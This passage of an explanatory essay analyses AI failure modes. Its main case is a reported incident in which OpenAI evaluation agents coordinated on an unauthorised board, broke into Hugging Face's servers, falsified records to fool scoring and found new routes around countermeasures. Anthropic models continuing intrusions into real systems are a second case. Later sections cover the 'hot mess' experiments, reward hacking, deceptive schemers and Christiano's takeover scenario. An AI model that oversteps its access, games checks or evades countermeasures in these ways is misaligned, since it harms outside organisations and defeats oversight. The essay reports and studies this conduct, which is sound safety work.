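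Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had started communicating on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the height of recruitment, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

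The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the report discloses any important removals. A more serious weakness is that they could not read all the records themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of them. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

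### Trying to satisfy a check that did not exist

Words such as "believed" and "wanted" describe here what the agents wrote in their step-by-step reasoning, which the investigators could read.

Much of the trouble began with impossible or nearly impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, they came up about 47 times as often as the other tasks.

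Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also examine the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how that check worked. None of this raised their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

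The two accounts differ slightly on the main motive. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scoring and were less interested in stealing answers. Their AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It classed the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' attempts as the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score and were not aiming to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the attack also said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

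The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent noted this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. A few refused to join. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The faulty-gauge test gives a different result for each piece of information. If the agents had known how the scoring worked, they would probably have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, though they would still have cheated. Knowing that the attack was out of bounds did not stop most of them. Their false belief about the scoring therefore helps explain how far they went, but their willingness to break the rules at all came from the unintended goal.

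### Damage and containment

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents later gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers) at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

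The table combines the dates from the two August reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They decide that they do not need to stop it. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI replaces it, which also erases the agents' messages. |
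| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and regain access to the internet. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of the OpenAI cluster. A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
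| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

People did stop the agents, but partly by luck. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the coordinators' runs on 12 July. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can hardly have ended the runs to protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took several more days to find out that the attack came from its own evaluation.

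Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the activity. Cruise's executives and the FAA could also have acted sooner. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It also says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it was not using on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and it has an interest in showing that the problem is fixable.

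Unlike the systems in the older accidents, the agents in early July found ways around countermeasures and falsified records. MCAS could do nothing more once pilots had cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but when OpenAI closed the routes its agents had been using and erased their messages, other agents found new routes within a day of the restart. Knight's trading program could not have hidden its trades, whereas about 7% of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests intended to fool the scoring program, not people, but the investigators could not exclude subtler ones.

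### What Anthropic's models took to be in scope

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

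In each run, the model had to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. The models therefore treated any system they could reach as part of the exercise, at least at first. They reacted differently as signs appeared that their targets were real.

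| Model | Conclusion about the target | Response | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised in every run that the system was real | Continued | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued | Put malicious software online for about an hour, which ran on 15 systems, and entered one security company's infrastructure |
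| Internal research model (one run) | Assumed a simulation, then realised that the target was real | Stopped | Broke into one company's application |

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software and settings around the model. Anthropic says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

This description fits the internal research model best. It acted on false information and stopped once it worked out the truth, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Mythos 5 also had good evidence of the truth but explained it away. It wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then took the computers' date of 2026 as proof that somebody had staged the environment. This was a serious error of judgement, and the model's very strong technical skills allowed it to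 do harm, just as the robotaxi in San Francisco did harm through the abilities that still worked.

Opus 4.7 is the difficult case, because it continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic's overall explanation is that models continued because they assumed a real target was part of the challenge, but in its detailed account it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have given the flag more weight than the harm to a real company. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published.

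The connection was already open, so no Claude model had to break out of anything. The incidents show that a failure of judgement can harm outsiders when the people in charge are wrong about the deployment context. Anyone who used Anthropic's description of its tests to estimate the maximum harm to other organisations would have arrived at zero.

### Was the break-in goal misgeneralization?

The attack on Hugging Face was wrong-goal pursuit in the broad sense, since agents competently pursued a passing score by means OpenAI had not intended. Goal misgeneralization is a narrower diagnosis and one of several possible interpretations.

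OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It found that *reward hacking*, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, had sometimes worked in training. One agent, for example, had to rebuild a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. A model that cheats because training rewarded cheating has learned from a faulty reward, whereas the agent in DeepMind's sphere experiment misgeneralized from a correct one.

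The communication between agents fits goal misgeneralization better. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the improvised channels began as a generalization from that training. One of its agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", much as the sphere agent followed the anti-expert. The communication is still an imperfect example, because OpenAI also found that training had reinforced some of it.

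The definition from Shah and colleagues is also hard to apply here, because it requires a system to be capable of achieving the intended goal, and no system can complete an impossible task. The definition can apply only if the intended goal included stopping and reporting that the task was broken. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and report in such cases, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

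Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training produced the behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs. The cause matters for prevention, since fixing faulty rewards will not necessarily correct a goal that a model misgeneralized from good rewards. It matters less for the claim that capability failures limit themselves, which does not depend on where a wrong goal came from.

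### A boundary that failed and harm that stayed limited

The break-in is direct evidence that a deployment context may not contain a competent system, as defenders of the self-limiting claim warn. OpenAI had built an environment meant to have no open route to the internet, but the agents made one by finding flaws that its engineers did not know about. Even if those flaws count as part of the deployment context, so that the ceiling was higher than anyone thought, nobody could have calculated it in advance. A ceiling that people can discover only after the damage cannot help them decide what to deploy.

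DeepMind's researchers described a speculative scenario in which a coding system breaks into other computers to win approval. Four years later, AI agents took the first step in that scenario for a similar reason.

The case is weaker evidence that wrong goals do more harm than incompetence. Nobody is reported to have died because of the break-in, unlike in the 737 MAX crashes. This is partly because the agents were looking for information about a test, and one of the main coordinators lost interest when Hugging Face's systems turned out to have no visible connection to it. Another agent could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds, even as it continued the intrusion. A model with a different goal might not have had these limits. The investigators had also agreed not to examine whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

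The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had impossible tasks, very large allowances of computing time and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround its public models. If that result holds up, the same models would be much less likely to attempt such an attack in ordinary use, though with millions of users, some attempts may still occur.

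OpenAI could also still switch the models off. By 25 July it had shut down the research model and the related models it knew of. It then found one more, rarely used version and shut that down on 29 July.

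## Do AI models fail inconsistently or consistently? The "hot mess" experiments

The deleted databases looked mostly like incompetence and the break-in at Hugging Face like the pursuit of a wrong goal, but a handful of incidents cannot show which kind of failure will become more common as models improve. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used experiments to study whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by behaving so inconsistently that their actions serve no goal. They expect mostly inconsistent failures, which they compare to industrial accidents. If so, Bundy and Domingos were right to worry about accidents, but the systems that cause them may be very capable.

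The title refers to the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which one of the paper's authors published in 2023. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, or how well a single consistent set of goals explains what an entity does. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

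This was a small survey of opinions, and it provides little evidence about danger. RobertM, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that coherence, in the sense the survey used, seems unrelated to how much harm one agent can do to others. A commenter on his post gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than it was with fewer than ten employees, but much more capable.

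### How to measure inconsistency

For the experiments, Hägele and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on anyone's impressions. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

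In the coding experiments, unit tests (small programs) checked whether the model's code worked. If a model passes a test in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, its error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The table applies these formulas to three invented models that each face ten tests.

| Model | Results | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
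|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes each test in 20% of attempts | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| B | Passes each test in 90% of attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| C | Always passes nine tests, never the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

Model B makes one-eighth as many errors as model A and has lower variance, yet its error-incoherence is far higher. This is because error-incoherence measures how inconsistent a model's errors are, regardless of how many it makes. Models B and C fail equally often, but a second attempt will usually fix model B's failure, while model C will never pass the tenth test.

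If a model passes every test at the same rate, its error-incoherence equals its pass rate, so error-incoherence rises as the model improves. A higher value therefore does not by itself mean that a model has become more erratic.

### Tasks and models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a model family that comes in several sizes. They did the research in the summer of 2025 as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. Companies have since released much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.

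| Setting | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer advanced science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU) | The correct answer |
| Coding | Fix 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | Code that passes every unit test |
| Safety | Answer questions about matters such as being shut down | The answer that the test's makers labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimizer | Imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

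For the first three settings, they collected at least 30 answers or attempts per question. On the multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so variance there includes both sensitivity to context and randomness in the model's choice of words. They used more than one formula for splitting the error and got similar results.

For the synthetic setting, the researchers trained small models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers). These models always chose the most likely next symbol, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same result. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points.

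### Longer reasoning, more inconsistent errors

In all four settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared among answers to the same question or task. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each coding task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

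The most striking example from the "hot mess" experiments is a safety question about disconnecting the model. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time the researchers asked. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it is not typical.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. As size increased, bias fell about as quickly on hard questions as on easy ones, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

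The synthetic optimizer gave a clearer result, with bias falling much faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. For example, if squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, total error is 0.4 and error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.03, total error to 0.13, and error-incoherence to 23%.

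This remedy works for answers but not for most actions, because an agent that has deleted a database cannot average the result with nine attempts that left it intact. Several copies of an agent could vote before acting, but voting would not help if they all shared the same bias. Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent, except with Claude Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference in consistency between naturally short and long answers.

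### Consistent failure need not come from a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign that a model is pursuing a wrong goal and variance as a sign of an accident. RobertM argues that bias can also come from lack of ability. The smallest synthetic models had a large bias because they got stuck on the way to the lowest point, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents built on 11 families of leading models, supports this objection. It classifies a model's failure as one of capability when the model consistently takes a wrong path on a task. When a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task, the study found that the failures came from drifting by chance away from a method the model could use. On this reading, a consistent failure is evidence that the model cannot do the task, not that it has a wrong goal.

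The accidents with older software also show that error-incoherence cannot replace the faulty-gauge test. MCAS and Knight's router followed fixed rules, so each would fail in the same way again under the same conditions. Both failures would score as almost pure bias, yet both were industrial accidents caused by missing or false information. The NORAD circuit that wrote random twos is a much better example of an inconsistent failure.

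High variance can also be misleading. Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random. A program that played such a game perfectly could score as highly incoherent if the measure compared its moves. Comparing final results would reduce this problem, but only where different moves lead to the same result.

In the same discussion, one author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He distinguished this from consistency within a single attempt, which the team had not studied. He also said that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

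An AI agent's failure can be unpredictable from one attempt to the next and still persist once it has begun, which matters for the claim that a failing system soon stops doing damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that, in long software engineering tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the rate rose from 5.3% to 58.1%. Hard tasks may explain part of the increase, since wrong steps would cluster there anyway. But the study also found that agents rarely noticed and corrected their first mistake. In 84.1% of failed runs, the last step looked correct by itself, so a supervisor who checks only the end may miss the failure.

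### How reassuring is an inconsistent error?

RobertM imagines a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of its error would be variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that this would stop it from coherently pursuing goals against human interests. Its errors would be inconsistent but very few, so it could be extremely effective.

Sohl-Dickstein, the co-author who proposed the hot mess theory, replied that this would be "a much better position to be in". He argued that when such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained into it, the goal would vary between copies and over time. He made an exception for a model that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

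His reply has some force when many copies are running. If a thousand copies face the same situation and each has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous error, about ten will fail. If instead 1% of situations cause every copy to make one, all thousand will fail together in those situations. High error-incoherence would make such correlated failures less likely, and it would support the DeepMind researchers' comparison of AI mistakes with human ones. But some errors of current systems are consistent, such as ChatGPT Health's repeated mistake about asthma. Incoherence also offers little protection if a single irreversible command from one copy can do the damage.

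They also disagree about "deceptive schemers", models that would hide a harmful goal until they could act on it. RobertM says the paper largely assumes such models away. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. This is true once a schemer has started to act, but while it was still behaving well in tests, its only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes, and it would look, as RobertM puts it, "incoherent" but friendly.

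These disputes stem from a disagreement about what counts as evidence about future AI. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in small systems to predict the errors of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do, because trends in the total error of language models have often continued as the models grew. RobertM thinks the synthetic experiment provides almost no evidence about such systems. Even if one accepts extrapolation in general, the trend with size is a weak basis for it. Sohl-Dickstein cites a positive link between intelligence and error-incoherence in two out of three settings, but those two are the opinion survey and the synthetic optimizer, and the results for actual language models were mixed.

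The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that systems which reliably optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect to get one without great effort. RobertM objects that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which companies build all the time. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that every useful property takes work. He says AI companies are working hard to make models complete long tasks, but that this work aims to reduce total error, regardless of how that error divides into bias and variance.

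### Length, difficulty and mixed causes

The link between reasoning length and inconsistency is the firmest result, but difficulty may be the real cause, since models reason for longer on harder questions. One commenter called the finding trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean more inconsistency, because if a test is so hard that a model never passes it, the error counts entirely as bias.

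Comparing long and short answers to the same question is a better check, because the difficulty is the same for both. But another explanation is that a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one can, and this could be a property of the question that has little to do with the model. The comparison also uses only about 15 answers in each half when a question has 30, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that their overall estimates settled at around 30.

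Inconsistent failures may also have several causes that need different remedies. An agent can lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up something it could easily have checked, or have all the relevant facts and still choose badly. Researchers could try to separate these causes by repeating the instruction just before a risky step, or prompting the agent to gather more information first, and seeing which failures disappear. Without such tests, a single score may combine faults as different as ignoring a code freeze and failing to check what an access token can delete.

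### What the authors revised

After the criticism, the team changed some of its wording. In its conference abstract, *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "error incoherence" and says that the effect of model size depends on the task and the experiment. The team kept its forecast of industrial accidents and its statement that larger models were more incoherent in several settings.

They changed the accompanying blog post more. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for its sloppy parts but maintained that RobertM was wrong about the paper. In the new version, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" for their forecast instead of "evidence", and they describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also removed a paragraph warning that incoherent AI is not safe AI and that industrial accidents can cause serious harm. In its place, they explain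 that their measure needs a well-defined target, so it reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

### What the forecast leaves open

Hägele and colleagues illustrate their forecast with an imagined AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The forecast covers only goals that nobody trained into a model, and they warn that badly chosen training objectives remain a problem. They believe the objectives in their experiments were close enough to what people wanted. But they worry that a wrong objective will account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable, because training removes the other sources of error. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, which OpenAI named as one of the patterns behind the attack on Hugging Face.

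The experiments measure what share of models' errors are consistent, which is at best indirect evidence of how often models will pursue wrong goals. They also don't measure harm, because a wrong answer to a science question does no damage, whether or not the model would repeat it.

The forecast could be right about which kind of failure will be more common without showing which kind will do more damage. Suppose that 99 of every 100 failures are inconsistent and cost $1,000 each, while one comes from a wrong goal and costs $1 million. The wrong goal then causes 91% of the losses. But if one of the 99 inconsistent failures is a reactor accident that costs $1 billion, the inconsistent failures cause more than 99% of the losses.

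## What set the size of the harm in each case

The damage one failure does can matter more than how often such failures occur. The table compares ten of the accidents described so far and adds the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed millions of computers. The ceilings are rough judgements based on what each system was connected to.

| Case | Kind of failure | Authority | Copies failing together | Time, and what ended it | Harm done | Ceiling |
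|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Capability | Drive on after a collision | 1 | 7 seconds; a second software error | One severe injury | People in or near the car's path |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Capability | Turn the stabiliser | 1 aircraft at a time | Minutes; the crash | 346 deaths in two crashes | Everyone aboard and anyone underneath |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Capability | Send orders to exchanges | 1 server, later up to 8 | 45 minutes; staff stopped the router | More than $460 million | Knight's capital, then other firms' money |
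| Flash crash, 2010 | Badly chosen objective, then a cascade | Trade without approval | Many different programs | About 30 minutes; a trading pause and returning buyers | A brief further fall of 5–6% in share indices | Unknown: it depended on other traders |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Capability | Raise an alert | Hundreds of hospitals | Years; hospitals replaced it, but some still used it in 2025 | Injuries unknown | Late treatment where staff relied on it |
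| Cost-predicting tool | Badly chosen objective | Rank patients | Similar tools assessed about 200 million people a year | Unknown; researchers exposed the bias | About 130 misallocated places at one hospital | About 1,300 places at that hospital |
| Patriot, 2003 | Capability | Fire automatically or with hurried approval | 1 or 2 batteries | One engagement each time; the missile hit | 3 deaths | Aircraft within range |
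| NORAD, June 1980 | Capability | Send warnings | 1 circuit feeding several command posts | 33 minutes; officers checked other sensors | A bomber alert | Nuclear war |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Probably capability | Delete data with a token it found | 1 | 9 seconds; the command finished | More than 30 hours of disruption | Everything the token could delete |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Wrong-goal pursuit | Attack test programs in isolation | About 700 agents | 2 days; many runs ended and Hugging Face locked out the rest | Intrusion on 41 servers, stolen credentials and code | Unknown: the agents found new routes |
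| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Capability | Load updates on customers' computers | About 8.5 million | 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair | Billions of dollars | Every computer that could receive the update |

The kind of failure predicts the size of the harm poorly. Harm from the capability failures ranged from one injured pedestrian to 346 deaths, and the crudest fault, a circuit that wrote random twos, could have done the most harm.

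### A rough formula

A simple formula makes such different cases easier to compare. It is an informal aid devised for this comparison, not a result from the research literature:

$$H = \min(d \times n \times t,\ C)$$

The harm $H$ grows with three factors until it reaches a ceiling $C$. The factors are the damage $d$ that one failing copy does per unit of time, the number $n$ of copies failing together, and the time $t$ until something stops them.

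Counted as one copy, Knight Capital's router lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the $2 million limit on its account in less than a second. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, the running time $t$ would have been very short.

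The medical tool that predicted costs caused harm slowly, across many hospitals. If one "copy" is a hospital like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, then $d$ is about 130 misallocated places a year and $n$ is about 2,000, which reproduces the rough national estimate of 260,000 places a year. Five years of use would misallocate 1.3 million places, though no single hospital would have seen anything dramatic.

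The formula fits some cases badly because it assumes damage accumulates at a steady rate. MCAS caused no injuries until the aircraft crashed, and PocketOS's customers suffered for more than a day after a command that took nine seconds. The factors can also depend on one another.

### What a competent system can change

The deployment context sets the initial values of $d$, $n$, $t$ and $C$ in the formula. In a capability failure, those values mostly stay where people set them, because nothing in the system selects actions that would raise them. A competent system with a wrong goal may act to raise these values if that helps it reach the goal, for example by gaining access, running more copies or delaying its shutdown.

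"Mostly" is necessary because a capability failure can change the factors by accident, for better or worse. The Cruise robotaxi's second error shortened $t$, while the Replit agent's false claim that nobody could restore the database might have prolonged the loss. People responding to a failure can also make it worse, as Knight's staff did when they put the old code back on seven more servers.

The asymmetry requires a system with enough skill, a goal that more access or time would serve, and surroundings with a weakness the system can use. A wrong goal alone is not enough, since the cost tool had a badly chosen target but could not raise any of the four values. The break-in at Hugging Face met all these conditions, but it does not show every step that alignment researchers worry about.

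| Step | Factor | Evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | $d$ and $C$ | Shown. Agents reached the internet, Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI cluster. |
| Recruiting copies already running | $n$ | Shown. About 700 agents joined the attack. |
| Starting new copies on outside computers | $n$ | Theoretical. |
| Getting round countermeasures | $t$ | Shown. Agents found new routes within a day of a restart. |
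| Resisting a shutdown | $t$ | Theoretical. OpenAI switched the models off. |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" among the behaviours in this and related incidents, which agrees with the first row. Recruitment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI had started every agent that joined. It increased the number of copies working on the attack but not the number in existence. The agents also prolonged their activity, but the investigators found no sign that they tried to stop people from switching them off.

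### Eight and a half million copies

A failing system can cause widespread harm without copying itself if people have already installed it on millions of computers. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

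CrowdStrike sent the sensor frequent updates containing patterns of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these updates. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The first patterns of this type accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the sensor never had to look for it. The tests also accepted any value for that piece, so they missed the mismatch.

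One of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in a 21st piece of information, which the sensor had not received. When the sensor looked for that piece, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A separate program had checked the pattern before its release but did not catch the error, because it was also built on the false assumption that the sensor would receive 21 pieces.

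The CrowdStrike outage was a capability failure in conventional software. The sensor contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty pattern was separate from them. The outage was a correlated failure rather than a cascade, because each computer crashed from the same file, whether or not others had failed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update reached about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft notes that many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

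CrowdStrike could have made $n$ much smaller. It released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release pattern updates in stages. If it had first sent the faulty update to a random thousandth of the affected machines and waited, about 8,500 would have crashed. It has since started releasing pattern updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

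Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restore those that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to apply the recommended fix to each machine by hand unless they could automate the process. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. In the formula, $t$ was therefore 78 minutes for the spread of the fault but days for some of the damage.

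Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has an interest in the subject. If its estimate is right, the average loss was at least $635 for each of the 8.5 million machines, since other organisations also lost money. $d$ varied widely around that average. The estimated loss was $143 million per airline and $6 million per manufacturing company, though the two groups may also have had different numbers of machines.

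The outage also reached hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) found network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care. They measured disrupted services, not harmed patients, and the timing alone does not prove that CrowdStrike caused every disruption.

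The crashed computers did nothing further, as the self-stopping reading of the claim predicts, but the harm came from their stopping. Airlines and hospitals needed the computers to work, so how much damage a crashed computer could do depended on how much its owner relied on it.

One accident cannot establish how large a loss can get, although Parametrix's chief executive said the outage showed the possible extent of such a loss "but also its boundaries" (Claims Journal, 2024). CrowdStrike says this fault could read memory in the wrong place but could not write to it arbitrarily. A fault that corrupted the data on every machine would have been harder to repair, even if it had reached the same number of machines in the same 78 minutes.

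### Could people recover from a larger failure?

CrowdStrike's customers recovered partly because most other systems still worked. More than 99% of Windows machines had not received the file, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help. If half of the world's computers had failed, the people repairing them might have had no communications, transport or electricity. A large $n$ can therefore increase $t$, and beyond some point recovery might become impossible.

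*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes this possibility part of the second of its two scenarios for how AI could end human control. In Christiano's account, machine learning tries out many programs and keeps those that score well. If some of these programs tended to increase their own influence, they would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to be given more responsibility. If people then favoured systems that seemed trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best way to gain influence.

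At first, such systems would be useful and look harmless. Some would occasionally fail badly, as in Christiano's example of an automated company that disappears with its investors' money. People would broadly understand the danger, but its size would be hard to estimate and preventing it would be expensive. If people were good at fixing small failures, they might never have a medium-sized one to warn them.

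Society would meanwhile become more dependent on automation, until it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A system that sought influence would have a reason to behave well while people could still replace it, but past that point its incentives would depend more on its position after a collapse.

Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when society is already vulnerable. The initial shock would set off a cascade like the one Shah and colleagues described in 2022, and frightened people would make mistakes too.

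Much of this cascade could happen even if no AI system had the wrong goals. A system that fails because conditions no longer resemble its training has a capability failure, and society cannot recover because it depends on such systems. A population that relied on automated farming, power and transport could suffer mass deaths if these stopped for long enough, whatever the cause. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without the machines' help unless they had made a large effort to reduce their dependence.

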